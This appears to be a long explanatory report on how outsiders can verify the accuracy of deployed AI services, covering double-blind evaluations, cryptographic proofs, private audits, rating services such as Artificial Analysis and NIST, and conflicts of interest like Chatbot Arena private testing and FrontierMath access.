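On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller ones. The auditors were AVERI, a nonprofit institute for evaluating AI, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined, another nonprofit, wrote the software that let each side submit files and approve the other's code. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the evaluation briefly, and Trask and colleagues describe it in detail.

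AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a safety test maintained by the consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the model's replies, and the auditors could not see the weights. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

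The partners published no scores, so the pilot demonstrates a procedure but provides no evidence about how well Gemini behaves. They also did not measure how much extra computing the pilot needed. Their figure of less than 5% comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the graphics chips. Trask and colleagues found that the main burden was the human work of drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code.

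The test ran on Intel and NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud. A sealed environment normally protects customers unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire against them. Here the cloud company, Google, was also the company being tested, and the auditors wanted to hide their questions from it. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the environment was running.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and two other weaknesses. Some of the code for running Gemini used proprietary functions that the auditors could not inspect or check against the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also can't rebuild the environment's operating system and get the same hash, because the build uses private signing keys. The pilot probably protected the questions much better than an ordinary API would have, since an accidental copy in a log became unlikely and a deliberate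 one would have required tampering. But the auditors still had to trust Google, more than they would have if the test had run in another company's cloud and they had checked the chip makers' signatures themselves.

The pilot used a single graphics chip. Trask and colleagues expect larger models to need many sealed chips connected by encrypted links, a setup they have not yet tried.

### What zero-knowledge proofs hide

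A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The systems proposed so far for certifying test scores this way hide things other than the questions. In *P4Bench*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues publish the questions and keep the *answers* secret. Anyone can inspect the questions and verify the result, and the correct answers don't appear online, where later models could learn them.

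P4Bench uses two kinds of mathematical puzzle, one of which asks for a hidden power. For example, which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23? The answer is 6, because 5⁶ is 15,625, or 679 × 23 + 8. With much larger numbers, the power is hard to find but still easy to check. An operator can prove that it knows the 6 without revealing it:

1. The operator picks a secret random number, say 9, and sends the remainder of 5⁹, which is 11.
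2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The operator computes 9 + 3 × 6 = 27 and sends 5, the remainder after dividing by 22. (The remainders of the powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps.)
4. The verifier checks that 5⁵ leaves the same remainder as 11 × 8³. Both leave 20.

Someone who didn't know the 6 could prepare for one challenge but not for all of them. The verifier can't work out the 6 because the 9 is random. Zhao and colleagues use a more general proof that also works for other calculations.

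The method suits only questions whose answers a program can check without an answer key, which rules out diagnoses. The proof also shows only that the operator has a correct answer, not that a particular model found it.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the operator publishes a hash of its model's weights, runs the model on a public test, and proves that a model with that hash produced the outputs. The auditor can verify the score without seeing the weights, but the operator still sees every question.

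A valid proof can be nearly worthless if the operator knows the test beforehand. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that such an operator can prove an accuracy of over 99% on the test with a model that scores below 30% on fresh questions of the same kind. The paper's remedy is to test each model on questions that are independent of the model and its training data. The clinic could use new scans for each test and require the operator to publish the hash before receiving them.

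### Secretly retrieving a few answers from many

Godinot and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation and hides only which inputs the auditor checks. The auditor and the operator agree on a large pool of inputs. The operator answers all of them and sends the auditor a short code that commits it to those answers without revealing them. The auditor then looks up the answers to a secret random selection of the inputs through *private information retrieval*, a way to read a database entry without revealing to the database's owner which entry was read.

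Suppose the pool contains four scans, which the operator has labelled 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third label. The auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0, each encrypted so that the operator can calculate with it but not read it. The operator multiplies each label by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results. The total is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can decrypt. Since the operator did the same work for every label, it can't tell which one the auditor wanted. A lookup takes about a millisecond in a 128-kilobyte database and under four seconds in an 8-gigabyte one. The auditor learns only the answers it looks up, so it can't use the pool to copy the model.

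Godinot and colleagues analysed the method for fairness audits. Suppose a lender's classifier approves 63% of one group and 37% of the other, a gap of 0.26, and the rules allow a gap of 0.25. In an ordinary audit with 200 people from each group, the operator can pass by altering two answers. If the auditor has included five verification queries and the operator fails to recognise each with probability 0.8, the formula for such queries gives

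probability of catching the operator = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ = 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)⁵ ≈ 2%

Now suppose the auditor secretly draws the 400 from a pool of 2,000, with 1,000 people in each group. The operator has to narrow the gap across the whole pool, and by more than 0.01, because the auditor's sample may happen to show a wider gap than the pool. Godinot and colleagues proved that an operator willing to fail with probability δ needs to alter no more than

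*m* = (true gap − tolerance + √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*ₘᵢₙ)) × *N*ₘᵢₙ

answers, where *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group in the sample and *N*ₘᵢₙ its size in the pool. For a 95% chance of passing, the square root is 0.209, and *m* comes to 220. With 220 alterations among 2,000 answers, the five verification queries catch the operator about 37% of the time.

The theorem gives a sufficient number of alterations, but fewer would also work. By the normal approximation, about 80 alterations would give the operator a 95% chance of passing, and the auditor would catch it only about 15% of the time. An operator that altered nothing would pass about 41% of the time, because the gap in the sample can be smaller than the gap in the pool. The pool still helps the auditor, but by less than a comparison of 2% with 37% suggests. More verification queries also help. With 50, the auditor would catch two alterations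 in the ordinary audit 18% of the time, and 80 alterations in the pool 80% of the time.

The method also works badly when one group is small. Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of catching unfairness when an operator hid half of it from an auditor with 50 verification queries. On COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, the pool raised this chance from 68% to 90% for unfairness by race. On a set of social media posts where the smaller language group made up 8%, the pool raised it from 1.5% to 2.8%. The pool figures assume that the operator alters enough answers to close the pool's gap completely. Fewer alterations would probably be enough to pass, so these figures probably overstate the benefit as well.

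Faking accuracy is harder than faking a smaller gap between groups. An operator can narrow a gap by approving more people from one group without knowing who deserves approval, but to raise its accuracy it has to find out which of its answers are wrong. To hide the clinic's fall from 92% to 85% on a known set of 400 scans, it would need a doctor to read about 190 of them to find 28 mistakes to correct. With a pool of 2,000 scans, it must correct about 175 of 300 mistakes to have a 95% chance of success, and the doctor would have to read nearly 1,200 scans.

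The chance that five verification queries catch the operator rises only from 25% to 30%, because the *share* of altered answers is similar in the two cases. So for accuracy, the pool's main effect is to increase the resources needed to cheat. The pool adds little work for the clinic, since only the 400 scans the clinic looks up need confirmed diagnoses. The other 1,600 can be undiagnosed scans of the same kind.

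An operator with a better model could run it on the whole pool, without needing a doctor, and keep using the cheaper model for patients. Private retrieval doesn't prevent this, but verification queries might detect it if the two models often disagree.

### The model tested and the model served

Under every method described so far, the operator can serve a different model after the test. A sealed environment can prove only which model was tested, and a zero-knowledge proof can only tie a score to a particular set of weights. Even a proof that the weights are the same would not be enough. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for verifying programming assistants, lists what else the operator controls: how the model samples words, its reasoning mode, the instructions and context the operator adds, and the precision of its arithmetic. Anthropic changed some of these in Claude Code in spring 2026 without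 changing the weights.

To close the gap, the operator would have to commit during the test to everything that affects the answers, then prove that the same combination produced each later reply. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for the model. A sealed environment runs the test, and a public log records the score with hashes of the model and the test. Users' questions then go to a second sealed environment, which stops if its model's hash differs from the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the question, the model and the score.

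Their prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without the protection. To fit the model into memory, they had to round its weights to 4 bits, and it scored 51.4% on an exam, compared with 58.9% for the version on the graphics chip. If an operator tested a rounded version but served the full one, the test would not cover the model in use, so the system can also certify that the rounded version was made from the full one. This does not certify that the two are equally accurate.

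Newer hardware avoids most of this overhead. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warned that running all tests and all replies in sealed environments would be practical only for a few critical systems. But Rajore and colleagues' measurements suggest that computing overhead is no longer the main obstacle for a model that fits on one graphics chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service, already on sale, that provides part of the solution. It runs a language model in a sealed environment and publishes which versions of the model, the serving software and the operator's instructions it may use.

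Zero-knowledge proofs could do the same job without trusted chips, but they are slow. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites 150 seconds per token for a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one processor core. *NanoZK* (2026) proves replies from models the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and the operator still reads the user's question.

Instead of proving every reply, the operator can answer at once and prove a reply later if a user challenges it, as South and colleagues suggest. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) similarly audits a small fraction of requests. If an operator uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests, 60 random challenges have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 1% of requests, the same chance requires about 300 challenges. The operator must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove. A language model's operator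 must also record the random choices behind each reply so that it can reproduce them.

The most useful version for the clinic would be a signed hash of the classifier, its settings and the software that prepares the images, sent with every result. If the hash changed, the clinic would know to rerun its 400 scans. If accuracy fell while the hash stayed the same, the clinic could rule out an unannounced change and look for the cause in its patients, its scanner or its answer key.

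## What third-party rating services do

With a signed hash, the clinic would know when to rerun its test, but it would still have to pay for the test. If 50 clinics use the same classifier, each would pay the same amount for nearly the same result. They could instead share one test or rely on a rating service that runs it for all of them.

### The economics of a shared test

Suppose a confirmed diagnosis costs £50 in doctors' time, so a test set of 400 scans costs £20,000. If each clinic expects early warning of a decline in accuracy to be worth £5,000, no clinic will build the test set alone, but splitting the cost is worthwhile for five or more. With 50 clinics, each would pay £400. In general, a test that costs *C* is worth sharing among *n* users if each values it at more than *C*/*n*.

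By paying £4,000 each, the 50 clinics could also confirm the diagnoses for 4,000 scans, which would cut the standard error of a 92% score from 1.4 percentage points to 0.4.

Getting the clinics to pay for the test is difficult. A published result is just as useful to a clinic that contributed nothing, so each clinic would rather let the other 49 pay. If they all do this, nobody builds the test. Restricting the results to paying members helps only partly, because a member can pass them on. The money usually has to come from someone with another reason to pay, such as a government, a charity or a company that sells related services.

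A shared test also doesn't exactly match any one user's cases. Suppose 10% of the shared scans show children, and an update lowers the classifier's accuracy on children from 83% to 73% but leaves it at 93% for adults. The shared score falls by one point, from 92% to 91%. At a clinic where 80% of the patients are children, accuracy falls by eight points, from 85% to 77%.

The rating service can reduce this problem by publishing separate scores for adults and children, which each clinic can weight by its own mix of patients. This works better with a large test. If a tenth of the scans are of children, a test of 4,000 scans includes 400 of them, and a ten-point fall in their score would be easy to detect. In a test of 400 scans, the same fall would be a difference of only four scans out of 40, which could easily be due to chance.

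Separate scores still don't account for conditions specific to one clinic, such as an ageing scanner or an old version of the hospital software. The clinic can easily check the software by sending the classifier a few undiagnosed scans that the rating service has also sent, then comparing its confidence scores with the service's. To find out how accurate the classifier is on images from its scanner, the clinic needs its own diagnosed scans.

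### Three kinds of rating

A *rating* is a published score for a model or service on a stated test. The information it gives a user depends on what the rating service compares.

A *launch rating* is a model's score at release. If the classifier scored 92% in January, a buyer could use that figure to choose it over a rival that scored 88%. The rating would still be 92% in June, even if the service's accuracy had changed since then.

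A *comparison between operators* tests the versions of one model that several companies sell. Suppose three companies sell the same openly released model, and in June their versions score 90%, 90% and 82%. A customer of the lowest-scoring company has a good reason to switch, but can't tell from these scores whether that company's version got worse or always scored lower. Comparisons can also mislead when the standard changes. If a rating service reports each score as a percentage of the score from the developer's own API, and that API gets worse, every other seller's percentage rises even though none of them has improved.

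A *record* tracks one deployed service over time, either using the same questions or using question sets that the rater has carefully linked. Only a record can show whether the service has degraded. Marginlab, LiveNerf and AI Stupid Level keep records, but the larger and better-known rating organisations mostly publish launch ratings and comparisons.

### NIST and Scale

NIST has tested face recognition software for about two decades. Any vendor may submit an algorithm, and NIST runs it on images that it withholds from vendors, often even after the test ends. According to Truong and colleagues, NIST tested all vendors' algorithms in the 2006 round on the same images in the same environment. NIST reports how often each algorithm makes a false match (declaring that two different people are the same person) and a false non-match (failing to recognise that two pictures show the same person).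 It has separate tracks for checking a claimed identity, searching a database and recognising masked faces, and it also reports how errors differ between demographic groups.

Vendors give NIST their software, so they never receive the test images, whereas the operator of a remote service would. But the rating applies only to the version submitted. An airport that uses a later version, or uses the same one on pictures from poor cameras, can't assume it will get the accuracy NIST measured.

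Scale, a company that sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers, runs private leaderboards for language models called SEAL. Experts write the questions for each subject, and Scale publishes its general method but not the questions. It may exclude a model that could already have been exposed to the questions through an API. This protects ratings made at launch, but it would make it hard to track a service's accuracy over time, because the first test exposes the service to the questions. Scale updates the leaderboards irregularly. Selling training data also gives it a possible conflict of interest.

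### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company that began as a side project in 2023, has tested more than 500 language and other AI models, and more than 1,000 endpoints. Its founders told Latent Space (*Artificial Analysis*, 2026) that they paid for the first tests themselves, which cost hundreds of dollars. Costs have since risen enormously, partly because the company repeats its tests until the 95% margin of error on its main index is no more than one point. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs are also squeezing the researchers who evaluate leading models for safety.

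Nobody pays to appear on the public site. The company sells reports to businesses and runs private tests, some of them for AI companies, so some of the firms it rates are also its customers.

Artificial Analysis' best-known product, the Intelligence Index, averages nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Some of the tests are public, while others use hidden questions, such as 657 tasks in which a model has to operate simulated business software. The index is designed for comparing models. It is a poor record of a service's accuracy over time, partly because one test, which carries 15% of the weight, is scored only when the company adds the model (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*), so that part of the index can't fall if the service gets worse.

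The index also changes often, with nine versions between January and November 2026, four of which began in September. Some versions replaced whole tests, and in August the company changed the language model that marks the answers to three tests. These revisions keep the index useful for ranking new models, which would otherwise all score close to the maximum on old tests. But if a model's index score fell between June and November, a reader couldn't tell from the two scores whether the service or the test had changed.

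Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes tests of speed and errors that run every six hours, with results averaged over the past five days. Each run draws new prompts from a large collection and sends the same ones to every endpoint. If a request fails because of the operator, its speed is recorded as zero. Like operators' service agreements, these tests do not cover accuracy.

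In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing the accuracy of companies that sell the same openly released model. It uses three tests, calculates each company's endpoint score on each test as a percentage of a reference score for the model, and averages the three percentages. If the reference scores were 60%, 80% and 50%, an endpoint that scored 54%, 80% and 40% would get 90%, 100% and 80%, which average to 90%.

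One test consists of 25 questions about long documents, each asked 25 times. The repetition averages out most of the randomness in a model's answers, leaving a standard error of at most two points for those particular questions. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* explains that the 25 questions are harder than average, so an endpoint's shortfall on them may differ from its shortfall in ordinary use. Low scores can come from rounded weights, a limit on reasoning or a cap on the length of inputs and outputs. On two models, the lowest-scoring endpoints produced only about half as much text as the reference, which suggests that some operators were cutting the model's work short.

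### How Artificial Analysis discourages special treatment

Some developers give Artificial Analysis a private endpoint for testing a model, but Artificial Analysis can't see what runs behind it. It therefore also opens accounts that the developer can't link to it, and uses them to test both accuracy and speed. Its founders call this their mystery shopper policy. They tell developers about it in advance, and say that none has objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors aren't cheating.

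The company has also written the policy into its terms for operators in its speed and accuracy comparisons. An operator may not identify the company's requests and treat them differently, send them to reserved machines, or run the model for them at higher numerical precision than ordinary customers get. It must confirm the model version and precision when asked. If the company's main account and its anonymous accounts get materially different results from the same requests, the company investigates. It may then publish the anonymous results, remove the operator from all its rankings, or disclose what happened.

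These penalties matter only to operators that value their place in the rankings, but a company that sells access to AI models probably does. A single clinic couldn't make a similar threat. The rules also leave a gap in monitoring, because comparing two accounts reveals special treatment but not a decline that affects both.

The table sets out the main facts about each programme.

| Programme | Questions | What it publishes | Who pays | How often it tests | Route to the model |
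|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition | Hidden images | Error rates and detailed reports | Run by a US government agency | Periodically | Vendors submit algorithms |
| Scale's SEAL | Hidden | Scores and general method | Run by Scale, which sells training data | Irregularly | API |
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | Some hidden, some public | Scores, methods and many prompts | Business subscriptions and private testing | When it adds a model, and after some revisions | API, with checks from anonymous accounts |
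| Artificial Analysis, speed tests | New selection each run | Speed, delays and error rates | Business subscriptions and private testing | Every six hours | API, with checks from anonymous accounts |

Nerf Bench, which dates from October 2026, also keeps its tasks secret, but it combines accuracy with cost. This can hide a drop in accuracy. Suppose a rating counts correct answers per dollar, and a service solves 80 of 100 tasks for $20, or four per dollar. If the operator switches to a cheaper model that solves 60 tasks for $12, or five per dollar, the rating rises by 25% although the service now fails twice as many tasks. A user who pays by the token will want to know about both changes, so it is better to publish accuracy and cost separately.

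### Consumer Reports

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that has tested products for about 90 years, keeps its testers' identities secret rather than its tests. It refuses free samples and advertising, and its shoppers buy cars from ordinary dealers at the retail price. One dealer later told the staff that he would have treated the customer differently if he had known where the car was going. In *Test AI, Against What?*, Delicia Hand, who leads the organisation's work on digital markets, puts the cost of buying products and sending out shoppers at more than $30 million a year.

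The rating service tests financial apps in much the same way. Its staff download the app, open and fund an account, move small sums and read the messages the app shows when something goes wrong. The company that makes the app doesn't know which account belongs to the testers. This procedure tests the product layer as well as the model.

The testers still need to define good service. Consumer Reports can rate a child's car seat because it has defined what the seat must do in a 35-mile-an-hour crash. Hand argues that without similar criteria, testing every financial AI product on the market would yield only anecdotes. US bank regulators' guidance on model risk, revised in April 2026, doesn't provide such criteria. It deals with harm to the bank and excludes generative AI, the kind that talks to customers.

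Consumer Reports published its *Consumer Finance AI Standard* in 2026, partly with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. The standard has nine principles, each with criteria and procedures for checking them, so that a laboratory, a regulator or a bank can run the tests too. It draws on Consumer Reports' earlier tests of payment apps, banking apps, cryptocurrency exchanges and investment platforms. It contains no scores for particular products.

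Consumer Reports' fifth principle, *Reliability and Operational Integrity*, is the closest to this subject. It requires correct and up-to-date answers, accurate calculations, such as compound interest, and consistent replies when different users ask similar questions. The product should also get little or no worse over a long conversation. An outsider with a few accounts and an answer key could test all of this and repeat the test every month to keep a record.

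The company also has to log every change to its models, code and settings, monitor performance after release, and promptly tell users when the service is degraded. An anonymous tester can't see the log, and the principle doesn't require the company to publish it. But a tester with a record of falling scores could check whether the company had told its users.

### Ratings that expire

A launch rating usually stays on a website until someone replaces it, even if the service has changed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that certificates of AI companies' safety and security list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. Each certificate would also define which changes are large enough to require a new assessment. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate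 until it had reviewed the case. The alternative is to give certificates a fixed expiry date.

The same rule would suit accuracy ratings. A rating of the clinic's classifier might read: "92% on scans of adults, version 4.1, default settings, January; valid until the service changes or until the end of June." If the operator released version 4.2 in March, the rating would expire because nobody had yet measured the new version, even if it was no less accurate.

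Operators don't announce every change, so the rating service would also need a small check of its own, such as resending a few undiagnosed scans each day. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend continuous automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest, including an API's behaviour, and a deep assessment once or twice a year of things that change slowly, such as a company's management. They also want companies to warn auditors of planned changes.

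The expiry date guards against changes that the check misses. In the study of 189 language-model endpoints, a user of one endpoint could expect a detectable change about every 14 months. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance that a launch rating described an earlier version of the service would be about 7% after one month, 19% after three months and 35% after six. Many of the changes in the study were probably harmless, so with a much shorter limit, a lot of money might be spent on retesting services that were no worse.

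Brundage and colleagues cite as precedents information security certificates, whose holders have to maintain their controls continuously, and aviation approvals, which a company must apply to amend if it no longer meets their conditions. But AI services change more often than most regulated products, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. A rating that expired at any difference would never be valid for long on the DeepInfra endpoint where nearly every check detected a change. A rating service could instead run a short, marked accuracy test after each alarm and withdraw the rating only if the score fell by more than a stated amount.

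### Permission to test

Anyone with an account can send questions to a public service, but the operator's terms could forbid automated requests, accounts under an assumed name or the publication of test results. A ban on publication would especially harm shared testing. A clinic could still test the classifier for its own use, but it couldn't share its results with the other 49, and each would have to pay for its own test.

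*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 2024) considers the legal risks for outside testers. They may face claims that they infringed copyright, broke a contract or got round the terms of service, for example by collecting data automatically. A 2021 US Supreme Court ruling on the main federal law against computer hacking may have made such research less risky, but independent researchers still worry about lawsuits.

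Several organisations and researchers who advised the agency proposed a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, limited to auditors who follow established good practice. Without this limit, the exemption could leave nobody liable for damage that a careless tester causes.

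These proposals mainly concern research into AI safety and other AI risks. Their wording would determine whether they protected someone who measured how well a chatbot answers tax questions. Protection from lawsuits alone wouldn't stop an operator from closing a tester's account.

A rating service can avoid some of these problems by getting consent first. Artificial Analysis tells developers that it will test their models anonymously, but not when or from which account. This gets their agreement while keeping most of the benefit of surprise. Users with enough bargaining power could ask for something similar in their contracts. The 50 clinics might jointly require the operator to allow automated tests, including tests from unnamed accounts, and to let them publish the scores.

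Some test data belong to other people, so the operator's permission isn't always enough. For example, NTIA says that checking a lending model for discrimination may require loan applicants' personal details. It notes that researchers usually limit the data they collect and disguise what is sensitive. Clinics that pool their scans would have to do the same, and would need a lawful basis for sharing them with both the rating service and the operator.

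## Whether a rating service can be trusted

The 50 clinics that share a test can't all inspect the questions without risking a leak, so they have to trust the rating service to report the classifier's score honestly. But the service may depend on the operator for money or access. Even an honest service can mislead users if its test covers too little of what they need the classifier to do.

### Payment by the rated company

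Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the three leading agencies systematically underestimated the risk that the mortgages behind certain securities would default. Raghavan (2019) recounts in *Rating Analyst Degrees of Freedom* that their favourable ratings increased demand for these securities, which let lenders finance mortgages that were too risky.

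Scholars disagree about why the agencies failed. Some blame payment by the rated companies, some blame weak oversight, and others blame regulations that made investors rely too heavily on ratings. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that support the first explanation. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the rated companies plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them.

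Raghavan suggests that ratings can be biased without anyone lying. Analysts choose which data to collect and which statistical methods to use, and they may favour choices that confirm what they already believe. Raghavan describes a simulation by psychologists in which researchers who could vary four details of their analysis found a "significant" effect in 61% of samples that contained only noise, instead of the intended 5%.

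A rating service can change which classifier ranks first by choosing how to weight the scores. Suppose one classifier scores 90% on chest scans and 70% on head scans, while its rival scores 82% and 80%. If both kinds of scan count equally, the rival wins by 81% to 80%. If chest scans count for 60% of the total, the first classifier wins by 82% to 81.2%. Either weighting is defensible, so nobody could prove that the service had chosen one to please a customer. The service should therefore fix the weights before it sees any scores.

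### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested whether auditors become more honest when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The rules barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off those who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

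The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the rules for their audits:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
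4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particles, a kind of air pollution. The engineers found that only 41% did. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously just below the limit, as the table shows.

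| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

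The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would have a reason to be lenient even with occasional re-checks, because it would bring repeat business.

Re-checks would be the easiest of these changes to apply to model ratings, because stored answers don't change. The engineers in Gujarat had to measure pollution on a different day from the auditor, when the level could have been different. Suppose a rating service marks 12 of the classifier's 400 answers as correct when they are wrong, which raises its score by three points. If a second laboratory re-marks a random 80 of the stored answers, it has a 93% chance of finding at least one of the 12.

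Central payment could also work for rating services. Clinics, insurers or a charity could pay into a fund that gives each service a flat fee high enough to cover proper testing. If contributions were voluntary, each clinic would prefer to let the others pay, but a levy on operators would probably need a law.

Random assignment matters most when the operator picks its own rater, such as when it commissions an evaluation to quote in its advertising. A service that tests through ordinary accounts chooses for itself which models to rate. But an operator could still reward a lenient service by buying its other products, and Artificial Analysis sells private tests to some of the companies it ranks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all such financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and that people observe a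 waiting period before moving between auditing and industry.

Gujarat's pollution regulator took part from the start and approved the changes under study, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. It could order plants to accept those changes and punish a plant for a bad result. A rating service has neither power, so it has to rely on customers to leave a vendor whose model rates badly.

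### Selling to operators and rating them

Scale ranks language models and also sells training data to their developers. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn that a company with both roles may favour its own customers, even unintentionally. They simulated a mild case in which nobody leaks the test questions, but the people who write a company's training data also judge the models.

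In one experiment, which of two models won a comparison, and by how much, depended on which company's model judged the answers. Researchers trained one model on 10,000 answers from GPT-4o and another on 10,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both new models then answered 805 questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each picked the better answer to every question. GPT-4o chose the GPT-4o-trained model's answer 50.7% of the time, and Claude chose that model's answer 39.1% of the time.

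The experiment can't show which judge was biased. Perhaps the model trained on Claude's answers was better and GPT-4o underrated it, or perhaps Claude overrated it. Human experts might disagree less than these two models did. But the result is a good reason not to let a company's own data writers decide a close comparison.

This problem is worst where marking is subjective, but it could affect the clinic too. Suppose the doctors who labelled the operator's training scans also wrote the rating service's answer key. If they regularly mistook a harmless shadow for disease, the operator's classifier would have learned the same mistake and would get marks for it. A rival classifier that correctly labelled the shadow harmless would lose marks. The rating service can reduce this risk by using different doctors and, where possible, biopsy results.

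Companies that sell access to many models, as Brown's does, benefit when customers fear that any one model may suddenly get worse. That is a reason to ask for the daily data behind the drift Brown reported in Claude Code, though it doesn't make the report false.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site gave a few large developers an advantage. These developers could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they liked best. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 openly released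 models together had received about 30%. A developer can use such data to train a model to suit the site's voters.

The Arena team replied that the study contained factual errors and that any developer could submit as many versions as it wanted. They also argued that private testing helps developers find out which version people prefer. Letting every developer submit unlimited versions still favours large companies, since a small developer is unlikely to have 27 to submit.

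Private testing can raise a score through luck, as with the operator that released the highest-scoring of 20 equally accurate classifiers. The Arena can remove this error by counting only votes cast after the release. But a developer can also use the tests to find the version that voters actually prefer, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Whether users benefit depends on whether they share the voters' preferences.

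Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, that reached second place in the Arena. The version it released to the public was different and came 32nd when the Arena tested it. The Arena team said that Meta had not followed the site's policy as they understood it, and they tightened the rules. Singh and colleagues recommended a public limit on the number of private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. A rating service could also publish how many versions each developer had tested, so that readers could judge how far a score might reflect picking the best of several versions.

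### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The following month OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Many people, including some of the mathematicians who had written problems, learned only in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

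Epoch's staff explained that their contract had barred them from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of o3's launch. They admitted they should have negotiated for more openness, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch then set out who owned the problems and who could see them, and prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI.

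The released version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI's earlier result came from a different version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch used a different selection of problems, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the test, but outsiders could not rule that out from a high score, because OpenAI owned the problems.

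The 50 held-back problems allow a better check, though still a weak one. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, the difference between its scores on those 50 and on 250 others has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the comparison would usually detect only an unfair gain of about 19 points or more. A rating service can avoid this issue by owning its questions and saying who paid for them before it publishes any scores.

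### What embedded assessors may publish

A rating service that wants more access than an ordinary customer has may have to accept limits on what it publishes. The clearest recent examples are the contracts of outside assessors who work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These assessors study safety rather than everyday accuracy, but an accuracy auditor who asked for similar access would probably face similar terms.

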